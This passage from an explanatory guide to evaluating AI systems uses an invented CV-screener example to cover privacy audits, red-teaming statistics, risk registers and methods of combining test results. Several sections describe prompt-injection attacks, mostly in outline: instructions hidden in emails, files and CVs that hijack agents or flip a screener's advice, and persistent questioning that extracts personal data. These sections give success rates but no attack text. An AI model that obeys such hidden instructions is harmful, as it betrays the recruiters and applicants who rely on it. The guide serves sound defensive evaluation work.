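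According to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, a provider that considers its model anonymous must document why and, in most cases, include the results of test attacks. Signs that these tests are needed include rare or repeated records, fine-tuning on personal data and the lack of differential privacy, all of which apply to the screener. A provider may instead argue that filters and access limits make the use of a system anonymous even though its model is not, but must then always include attack results.

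The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. If an easy attack succeeds, the provider can stop and assume that all the training data are equally exposed, or continue testing to find out which kinds are exposed. In its example, simple queries to a hospital's model reveal public data from its original training but no medical reports from the fine-tuning. The hospital could use harder attacks to find out whether the reports are safer than the public data.

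Both regulators say that resisting one attack is not evidence of resistance to others. A useful audit report therefore lists every attack the auditors tried, who ran it, when and with what access. The CNIL also recommends repeating the analysis regularly as attacks improve.

### Leaks that training-data audits miss

A system can reveal personal data that its model never learned. Suppose the employer adds a tool that finds similar past applications and summarises them for the recruiter. The tool stores the applications in full, so it can reveal them even if the model has memorised none of them, and differential privacy in training does not protect them.

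Testers can check whether the tool reveals restricted applications by putting invented ones in the document store, restricting them to one office, and trying to obtain the details while logged in as recruiters from another office. If 12 of 600 requests succeed, the leak rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.5%. The testers should also check which documents the tool retrieved for the other 588 requests. If it retrieved a restricted application but left it out of the summary, a differently worded request might reveal it. If all 12 leaks have the same cause, such as a permission check that skips attachments, the interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

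Some assistants also store notes between conversations. A recruiter might mention an applicant's illness in one conversation, and the assistant might repeat it to a colleague a month later. To check for this, testers enter invented facts from one account and ask about them from another, then delete the facts and ask again from the original account. If other accounts obtain none of 300 facts, the true leak rate could still be about 1%. If 45 of the 300 remain available after deletion, the system is failing to delete 15% of what users ask it to delete. An audit of the model's training data would not have found this fault.

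A model can also infer traits that an applicant never states. A graduation year suggests an age, and voluntary work for a church suggests a religion. These inferences can come from general patterns, so they may not breach the inference criterion. The EDPB draft gives the example of a bank that uses anonymised records of past loans to predict that a new applicant will fail to repay. The prediction is personal data about the new applicant, but the loan records can still be anonymous. Similarly, a screener could protect the privacy of everyone in its training data and still infer a new applicant's age.

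To measure how much the text of an application reveals about age, the employer could ask 400 applicants whether they are over fifty, with their agreement to use the answers for testing. It would then remove dates of birth from their applications and have the model guess who is over fifty. Suppose 100 are over fifty, and the model identifies 70 of them but wrongly labels 30 of the other 300 as over fifty. Its true positive rate is 70% and its false positive rate is 10%. A paired test that changes only the graduation year would then show whether this clue to age affects the screener's advice.

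## What adversarial testing adds and how to record its results

Adversarial testers choose inputs that might make the system fail, whereas a performance test uses inputs that resemble ordinary ones. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. This rate means little unless they also state what the attack was and how many tries it had.

An attack success rate doesn't show how often the system will fail in use, because that also depends on how many people attack it. Suppose an attack on a screener works one time in five. If one applicant in 200 tries it, the attack changes the advice on one application in 1,000. If a video makes the attack popular and one applicant in four tries it, the attack changes the advice on one in 20. Testing the screener can't predict how many applicants will try the attack.

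### What the rate depends on

A system that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones designed for it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Testers hid malicious instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent read while working. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the red-teamers had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

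The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. When CAISI repeated the attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for one try to 80% for 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly succeed, so some of these attacks must have worked far less often than others. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate for many tries from the average for one.

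Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how comparing attack success rates can mislead when the number of tries differs. One study reported that its method got a model to comply with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. But the study's method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. Even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, and although that study judged success differently, the similar rates suggest that much of an attack's apparent power may come from repetition.

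The success rate also depends on what the system can do and see. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included an attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

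### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Testers often use another language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and its errors distort the measured success rate. When real successes are rare, most of the measured ones can be false. If the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, which exceeds a 5% tolerance. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second.

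*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which made the test hard, but these are the responses that published success rates count. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, and the attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add successes that the judge missed.

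### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

By the rule of three, 200 failed attempts suggest a true success rate below about 1.5%, but only for the same attack in the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 had such a result in the coding environment and was still vulnerable elsewhere. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on its successor, Opus 5, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the success rate on a more general test was 2.0% after 15 attempts.

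The software developer Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempted attacks had failed. He still advised against using a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to identify a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. Results can also vary with the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model, and researchers have questioned whether red teaming can give reliable results at all. Two competent teams could therefore test the same screener and reach different conclusions.

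*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as covering all the harms a system could cause. The paper sets out to address the criticism that in-house teams fall short of this aim because they know too much about the system, rely on the developer's categories of harm or are not diverse enough. For example, an engineer who wrote the screener's instructions is likely to try the tricks that those instructions already guard against.

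### The case for pairing it with ordinary tests

Red teaming began in military war games as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. They propose both model-level red teaming, which looks for the limits and unexpected behaviour of the trained network, and system-level red teaming, which runs from the first idea to the system's retirement and starts by asking whether the task needs AI. A system-level team might ask what happens if recruiters stop reading the applications the screener rejects.

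Majumdar and colleagues also recommend pairing red teaming with ordinary testing, because red teaming is only one part of evaluating a system. Conventional benchmarks and automated single-message attacks miss much of what happens when people use a system in real conditions. The researchers want red teams to use realistic scenarios and consider both immediate outputs, such as errors and bias, and later effects, such as changes in users' behaviour.

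Their paper argues from systems theory and experience in cybersecurity, and doesn't test whether pairing finds more flaws. But pairing makes statistical sense because testers often need an ordinary result to compare with an attack result. The screener advances 10% of unqualified applicants even without any tricks in their applications. If testers added hidden instructions to 200 randomly chosen unqualified applications and the screener advanced 20, the instructions might have had no effect.

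A red team can use failures recorded in ordinary tests to decide where to look, and testers can add a successful attack to those tests for every later version of the system.

### Bias, privacy and accuracy under pressure

A system may treat groups equally when requests are neutral but not when a user pushes it towards a stereotype. In late 2024, a Singapore government agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias, covering nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks, but they don't report how often the models gave biased answers. Measuring that rate would require agreement on what counts as bias, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite stereotyping as a harm whose definition people dispute.

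The employer could avoid part of this problem by adding pressure to its paired test. Testers would attach the same note to both versions of each application, perhaps saying that the manager wants someone who will "fit in with a young team". If the gap between the two versions is 1 percentage point without the note and 6 points with it, the note has widened the gap by 5 points.

Adversarial privacy tests usually rely on persistent questioning. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested two agent systems with 120 scenarios for each kind of risk. A typical privacy scenario began with an innocent request for contact details and escalated over several messages. A multi-agent stock-advice system had a privacy risk score of 65%.

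That score is the average share of criteria violated per conversation, not an attack success rate. A language model checked each conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, and findings that a person confirmed got slightly more weight. A score of 65% could mean that about two-thirds of the conversations violated every criterion or that every conversation violated about two-thirds of them. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, also replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a baseline agent, which removed the attacks most likely to fail. The study is therefore better evidence that these systems had privacy failures than of how often an attacker would succeed.

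The largest of these studies, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), analysed a public competition to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

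The overall figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened. An attack on the screener wouldn't need to do this, because the recruiter sees only "advance".

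Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, including the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to such attacks, not as the frequency of real attacks. Even "upper bound" may be too strong, since they say a few skilled participants probably influenced the results disproportionately, and a larger group of such people might have found more successful attacks.

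CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once and that more capable models were not always more robust. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was less likely. A team with little time could therefore start with attacks that have worked on robust models.

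### The screener's results

The employer's red team, whose results are also invented, takes 200 applications from unqualified people the screener has rejected. It adds hidden instructions to each one and uploads it through the recruiters' page. The screener now advances 30 of them, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.7% to 20.6%. The whole interval is above the 5% tolerance, so the screener fails.

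The team uses rejected applications so that each success is a change in the advice. It should also resubmit the unaltered versions, because the advice can vary between runs. If 4 of those advanced, the hidden instructions would account for only about 26 of the 30 successes, which is still 13% of the applications.

The 15% is an average over all the wordings the team tried. Suppose it tried ten wordings on 20 applications each, and two of them produced 28 of the 30 successes. An applicant who knew those two would succeed 70% of the time. The report should therefore give the results for each wording as well as the average.

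The team then retests the canaries. In the privacy audit, an ordinary prompt had extracted none of the 1,000 reference numbers. The testers now ask the model about each planted application up to 20 times, changing the question after each failure, and extract 4 numbers. That is 0.4%, just under the 0.5% tolerance, but the interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.0%, so the result doesn't establish that the leak is within tolerance. The earlier pass now applies only to the simpler attack. The 4 extractions also prove that the model can reproduce details from individual applications.

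### What to record

A risk register lists each possible harm with its evidence, tolerance, owner and decision. Red-team findings belong in the same entries as the ordinary test results for those harms, so the assessors can consider them together. The table shows a record for each of the two attacks.

| | Hidden instructions | Persistent questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unqualified people take up interviews | Details of past applicants leak |
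| Attacker assumed | An applicant who can only upload a file | Someone who can send messages directly to the model |
| Tries | 200 applications, once each | 1,000 canaries, up to 20 questions each |
| Successes | 30, counted when the advice changes to "advance" | 4, counted when the whole number is correct |
| Severity | Moderate, since a recruiter may notice at interview | High, since nobody can take the details back |
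| Does it repeat? | 27 of the 30 succeed on a second run | 3 of the 4 succeed in a new conversation |
| Register entry | Manipulation by applicants | Leaks from training data |

Severity needs its own line in the record because a success rate counts every success equally. The five tasks in CAISI's experiment ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate of 57% doesn't show how widely they differed in success and damage. An attack that rarely works may still deserve attention if it would do serious harm. A leak that doesn't recur also stays in the record, because an attacker needs to obtain a reference number only once.

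The testers should also keep the full log of every attempt, including the settings and the judge's verdict, so that another team can recalculate the rate for a different number of tries or a stricter definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often impossible to correct a misleading comparison without such detailed logs.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard templates for reporting flaws, because the same flaw may affect several systems and more than one organisation may need to act. If the hidden instructions also work on the original model that the employer fine-tuned, other companies' screeners may have the same weakness. In that case, the employer should send its record to the model's developer.

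## Combining the findings into a decision

The assessors work through the risk register one harm at a time. They enter each finding under the harm it relates to and merge findings that describe the same fault. If they know how many people a harm could affect, they convert its rate into an expected number of cases. They then compare each result with its tolerance, decide what to do and record what remains uncertain.

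### From findings to register entries

Sorting findings by harm brings together results from teams that may never have read each other's reports. For example, the privacy audit extracted 0 canaries and the red team extracted 4. Both results belong under "details of past applicants leak" because they measure the same risk, and the stronger attack gives the better estimate of it. If they were filed separately, they would look like a pass for privacy and a minor success for the attackers.

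A single fault can also produce several findings. Suppose the screener's software scrambles two-column CVs, which are more common in group B. The performance testers will find qualified people wrongly rejected, the bias analysts will find a gap between groups, and whoever resubmits the CVs as plain text will find that the advice changes. All three findings need the same repair, so the register should describe the fault once, with one owner, but list it under each harm it causes, because the harms have different tolerances.

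The next step is to convert the rates into numbers of applicants. The employer expects its next 10,000 applicants to resemble those in the test, with 3,000 qualified and 7,000 unqualified. It expects 4,000 of the 10,000 to come from group B, including 1,000 of the qualified applicants. These figures and all the screener's results are invented. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Harm | Calculation | Expected cases | Range |
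|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors advance unqualified people | 10% of 7,000 | 700 | 600–820 |
| Ordinary errors turn down qualified people | 23.3% of 3,000 | 700 | 600–810 |
| Group B loses more qualified people than it would at group A's rate | 10 points of 1,000 | 100 | 25–175 |
| Hidden instructions advance unqualified people, if 2% of them try | 15% of 126 | 19 | 13–26 |
| The same, if all of them try | 15% of 6,300 | 945 | 670–1,300 |

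The manipulation figures are calculated from 6,300 people because the screener would advance the other 700 without manipulation. The 19 or 945 are therefore added to the 700 ordinary errors. But the 100 people in group B are already among the 700 qualified people turned down, so adding them would count them twice.

The leak doesn't fit in this table because it harms past applicants. If their details leak at the same 0.4% rate as the canaries, 40 people would be affected for every 10,000 past applications. But someone would have to send messages directly to the model and ask up to 20 questions about each application. The employer doesn't know how likely that is, so the register keeps the 0.4% rate with these conditions noted beside it.

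The upper limit on the extraction rate has also risen, from the 0.3% suggested by the weaker attack to about 0.9%, so the result no longer meets the 0.5% tolerance. The new figure is a one-sided 95% limit, meaning that if the true rate were 0.9%, the red team would have had only about a 5% chance of extracting 4 canaries or fewer.

### Separate tolerances that must all be met

The employer passes the screener only if it meets every tolerance. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign, has its own limit, which the assessors set before seeing any results. The upper confidence bound on the error rate must fall below that limit, and a good overall score can't compensate for a failure. The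 paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on a real system.

The best reason for separate tolerances is that different failures harm different people. A more accurate screener does not help a past applicant whose cover letter has leaked, so the gain in accuracy does not obviously make up for the leak.

The rule has three weaknesses. Each extra test makes an acceptable system more likely to fail by chance, as comparing many groups does. A pass or fail result also doesn't show how far a measurement is from its tolerance, so it doesn't help the employer decide what to fix first. Finally, the rule doesn't cover harms that have no tolerance, which for the screener are its overall rejection of qualified people and its vulnerability to membership inference.

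Harms can also be tolerable separately but not together, so someone has to consider the total as well as each harm. A screener that only just met the employer's tolerances could give 2,000 of 10,000 applicants the wrong advice, reject 50 extra qualified people in group B and let one in twenty manipulated applications succeed.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score puts all the results on a common scale and averages them. Suppose the assessors give the screener 95 points for performance, 90 for privacy, 70 for equal treatment and 25 for resistance to manipulation. Whether the higher scores can offset the 25 depends on the formula, and *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) classifies formulas by whether they allow this.

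| Formula | Can a good result offset a bad one? | Screener's score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes, at a fixed rate (fully compensatory) | 70 |
| Geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product) | Yes, at a growing cost (partially compensatory) | 62 |
| Minimum | No (non-compensatory) | 25 |

With a pass mark of 60, the screener passes under two of the three formulas. If one test has weight w and the others all score 100, the arithmetic mean is at least 100(1 − w). With four equal weights, a screener that failed on every manipulated application could still score 75. Lonkar proves that such averages can hide a critical failure.

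*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the formula for combining results affects real models' scores. The study tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks, varying each item's wording or framing in four ways and also placing it in a simulated work setting. The dashboard can average all the results or keep only the lowest result for each item. Switching from the average to the lowest cut the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

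Some of that fall could be chance. If a model has a 90% chance of a good answer in each of five independent conditions, its average score is 90, but it gives good answers in all five only 59% of the time. A drop of 31 points could come from inconsistency alone, without any condition being especially hard. The dashboard's worst-case score is also an average, taken over each item's lowest result, so one disastrous answer barely changes it.

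The weights can decide the ranking too. The dashboard lets users combine a model's safety score s with its capability c, on the grounds that a more capable model could do more damage:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Changing w can reverse the ranking of two models even when their measurements stay the same. For example, one model might score 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and a weaker one 60 and 20. When w is 0, the first model leads by 80 to 60, but when w is 0.5, it trails by 57 to 69.

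In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and recruited for convenience, but the result suggests that people who see a single score may overestimate what it covers.

Weighted scores make trade-offs explicit, and people who disagree with the weights can change them and see how the scores differ. They are most useful for choosing between screeners that already meet every tolerance, because then a high score cannot hide an unacceptable failure.

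### Likelihood–severity matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. Matrices are attractive because people with different backgrounds can fill one in quickly and argue about where a harm belongs. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard that lists ease of use and quick ranking as strengths of matrices. The standard also lists two limitations: ratings vary between raters, and nobody can add up the entries to work out, for example, how many low risks equal a medium one.

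The best-known mathematical criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks. For the screener, 19 and 945 successful manipulations per 10,000 applications both count as "occasional" in the military-style scheme that Khlaaf adapted, although the second rate is about fifty times the first.

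Risk matrices can even rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox's work about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills are rated a medium risk because their severity is negligible, while the large spill is rated a high risk. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

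Cox showed that a risk matrix can routinely rank risks in the wrong order when severe events are rare and minor ones common. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each into low and high at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A harm with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. Its calculated risk is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. A harm with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is high only on severity, so the matrix rates it medium, but its calculated risk is only 0.035. In this case, every harm rated medium has a smaller calculated risk than every harm rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

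Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this happens with real hazards, using twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. The severe infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented hazards that followed the same overall pattern. They concluded that matrices can inform a decision but shouldn't drive it, which seems fair because a matrix's errors depend so much on where the hazards lie.

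Numbering the rows and columns makes matters worse if people multiply the numbers. Krisper points out that the ranks give only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a product of 8 has no clear meaning. An assessment that has measured a 15% success rate loses information by converting it to "likelihood 4".

### Scenario estimates

A scenario estimate follows the steps from a hazard to a harm and puts a number on each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a version for large-scale dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, then estimate how much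 a model with given test scores would change each number.

Data are scarce for most of these numbers, so experts estimate a most likely value and a range for each. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a distribution of outcomes. Decision-makers can compare a result such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum" with a threshold.

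The manipulation figures for the screener are a simple estimate of this kind. Sampling error in the success rate changes the expected number of cases by a factor of about two, from 13 to 26, but the share of applicants who try the trick changes it by a factor of fifty. Testing another thousand manipulated applications would therefore improve the estimate much less than finding out how many applicants hide text in their CVs. The employer could start by searching the applications it already has.

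The method's result can look more solid than the guesses behind it, and it leaves out any scenario nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly, and they don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as being at an early stage, and says that models must combine tests with usage data and incident reports.

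The estimated probability also depends on how the event is defined. If 2% of unqualified applicants try hidden instructions, the chance that any given application succeeds this way is 0.19%, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 does is almost 100%. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that a company could choose whichever definition makes its system look safer, which they call "risk hacking". It could also assign zero probability to a harm it has never observed, so collecting less data could make its system look safer. They recommend reporting estimates under several definitions.

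To compare different harms, scenario estimates often multiply each one's probability by its severity and add the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Severities must be measured in a common unit, usually money, and the choice of prices can produce odd results. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. At that price, 40 leaks would cost €16,000. At €100 each, 700 wasted interviews would cost €70,000. By this calculation, the employer should worry far more about interviews than about leaks, which reverses the priorities it set in its tolerances.

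Expected risk can also make a catastrophic but very unlikely harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors identify severe harms before they consider probability. They argue that the AI Act already works this way, because it bans some uses based on how severely they affect fundamental rights. Starting with probability would discard rare harms before anyone assessed their severity.

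### Structured written arguments

A safety case sets out a claim, such as "the screener is acceptably safe for these jobs", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts test results, comparisons with a baseline, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works as evidence. A safety case can therefore use findings that can't be expressed as a score, such as an interview in which recruiters admit that they rarely read rejected applications.

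The argument can also state the conditions on which a result depends. For example, the claim "past applicants' details are safe" might depend on the extraction tests and on a rule that nobody outside the engineering team can send messages to the model. If the employer later adds a chat window, a reader can see which claim is no longer supported. Scenario estimates can also serve as evidence in the argument, and Murray and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

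*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that high confidence in an argument's main claim requires extremely high confidence in every smaller claim that supports it. If the screener's case rests on four independent claims and the assessors are 95% sure of each, they can be only 81% sure that all four are true. To be 95% sure of all four, they would need to be almost 99% sure of each.

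The same paper criticises simple calculations like this one for assuming that the claims are independent. The screener's measured accuracy and the measured gap between groups both depend on the same recruiters' judgements of who is qualified. If those judgements are wrong, both claims may be wrong. A well-written argument can persuade readers even when the evidence is weak, so the employer should still state its numerical tolerances and show whether the screener meets them.

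### NIST's tree of measures

NIST's ARIA programme combines red teaming, model testing with a fixed set of prompts, and field testing in which people use the application for an ordinary task. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were planning travel, planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot.

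*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a "measurement tree" that combines the results. The bottom level contains individual answers from users and expert annotators, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. The next level summarises the answers to each question. Above that, one branch combines the annotators' scores and another the users' scores, and these two feed into a score for each kind of testing. Most of these steps use a mean, but some in field testing use a median. The score at the top of the tree is the highest of the scores for the three kinds of testing.

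NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications. The last row, added here for comparison, shows what the top-level scores would have been if they had been calculated as means.

| | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
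| Mean of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Each application got its highest score from a different kind of testing, which is good evidence for using all three kinds. For meal planning, users in field testing were fairly satisfied, but annotators who read the answers to the fixed prompts found serious problems. The users may have missed these problems, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests.

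Taking the maximum at the top of the tree prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but the means lower down can still hide high scores. Annotators gave the travel planner 7.41 for superfluous information in field testing, yet its overall score was 2.88. The maximum also makes the overall score sensitive to noise. The meal planner scored 6.30 because of high scores from small samples, which the maximum carried into the overall score.

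The pilot trees had no measure of uncertainty, and each application had a different task, so NIST warns against ranking the applications. The trees covered only validity and reliability, but NIST's slides for the programme include planned branches for seven qualities, including fairness. In the slides, NIST also insisted that the result is the whole tree, not a single number. GovCIO Media reports that later versions will let agencies adapt the scores to their own risk tolerances, and that ARIA is not a certification scheme.

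NIST has continued this work with an ARIA planning manual, published in September 2026, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing customised assessments. A tree would be a good way for the employer to organise the evidence, with a branch for each harm and the individual applications at the bottom. The employer would still need tolerances to turn the evidence into a decision.

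### What developers publish

Leading AI developers publish test results and the frameworks they use to judge them, but the frameworks don't always state a numerical risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 0% on expressing risk tolerance quantitatively. The framework refers to capability levels at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the evaluation found no definition of severe harm and no probabilities.

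In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared the model's bias with that of its predecessors. Such a comparison can show that a model is no worse than the last one, but not whether the last one was good enough. Someone who wants to use these results for a hiring tool has to decide for themselves what results are acceptable and how to combine them.

### The decision on the screener

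The employer chose separate tolerances before testing, so it applies them now.

| Harm | Result | Tolerance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 86% accuracy, interval 84.5% to 87.5% | At least 80% | Meets it |
| Unequal errors | Gap of 10 points, 90% interval 3.7 to 16.3 | At most 5 points | Not shown to meet it |
| Leaks from training data | 0.4% extracted, upper limit near 0.9% | At most 0.5% | Not shown to meet it |
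| Manipulation | 15% success, interval 10.7% to 20.6% | At most 5% | Exceeds it |

The screener passes the accuracy test but not the other three, so the employer cannot release it yet. The register should distinguish between the last two outcomes in the table. The screener is clearly too easy to manipulate, and more testing of the same version would not change that. The leak and the gap between groups might both be within their tolerances, but the employer promised to release the screener only if the evidence showed that they were.

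The tolerance applies to the success rate of hidden instructions because the employer can control how easily the screener is fooled but not how many applicants try to fool it. A manager might still want to release the screener because hidden instructions would add only 19 unqualified people to the 700 who advance through ordinary errors. But the 19 depends on a guess about how many applicants will try the trick. If more try it, the number could approach 945 without any change to the screener.

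Each failed entry gets an owner and an action. One engineer has to stop hidden text from reaching the model. The owner of the gap between groups has to trace the cause of the wrong rejections in group B. The owner of the leak has to limit who can send messages to the model and decide whether to retrain it. The screener then has to be tested again, since any of these changes could affect the other results.

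The employer still has not set a tolerance for the overall rejection of qualified people or for membership inference. Because release has to wait anyway, it can set both before the next round of tests.

The register also lists what the tests left unknown, with the evidence that would settle each point:

- Nobody knows how many applicants will try to manipulate the screener. A search for hidden text in recent applications would give a first estimate.
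- Recruiters may correct many of the screener's errors or almost none, which a trial with recruiters could measure.
- Real applications may leak more or less than the canaries did. The auditors could compare the two by trying the same extraction attack on a sample of real ones, under strict access controls.
- The recruiters who judged the test applications may have undervalued some qualifications. A second panel could judge a sample again, starting with group B.

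## How fixing one problem can worsen another

Each of the employer's fixes to the screener could worsen a result that another team has already measured. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys such side effects and proposes two common causes. One is overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The other is memorisation, measured as how much more likely the model is to label a record correctly if it trained on that record. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits much of the experimental evidence.

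### Private training can cost small groups more accuracy

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) stopped extraction in the experiments on repeated personal details but made the models less accurate. Small groups can bear most of that loss because clipping and noise both suppress rare patterns. Unusual records tend to produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. With a limit of 1, a gradient of 2 loses half its size and a gradient of 20 loses 95%. If a batch contains 250 similar records and three unusual ones, the clipped gradients of the similar records can add up to 250, compared with at most 3 for the unusual ones. The same amount of noise can then obscure the contribution of the three while hardly affecting that of the 250.

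Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to test how differentially private training affects accuracy on an underrepresented class. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. After ordinary training, the model was 97% accurate on 8s and 99% on 2s. Clipping the gradients or adding noise to them, each on its own, lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Differentially private training does both, and at an ε of about 6.2 it lowered accuracy to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it only by weakening the privacy guarantee.

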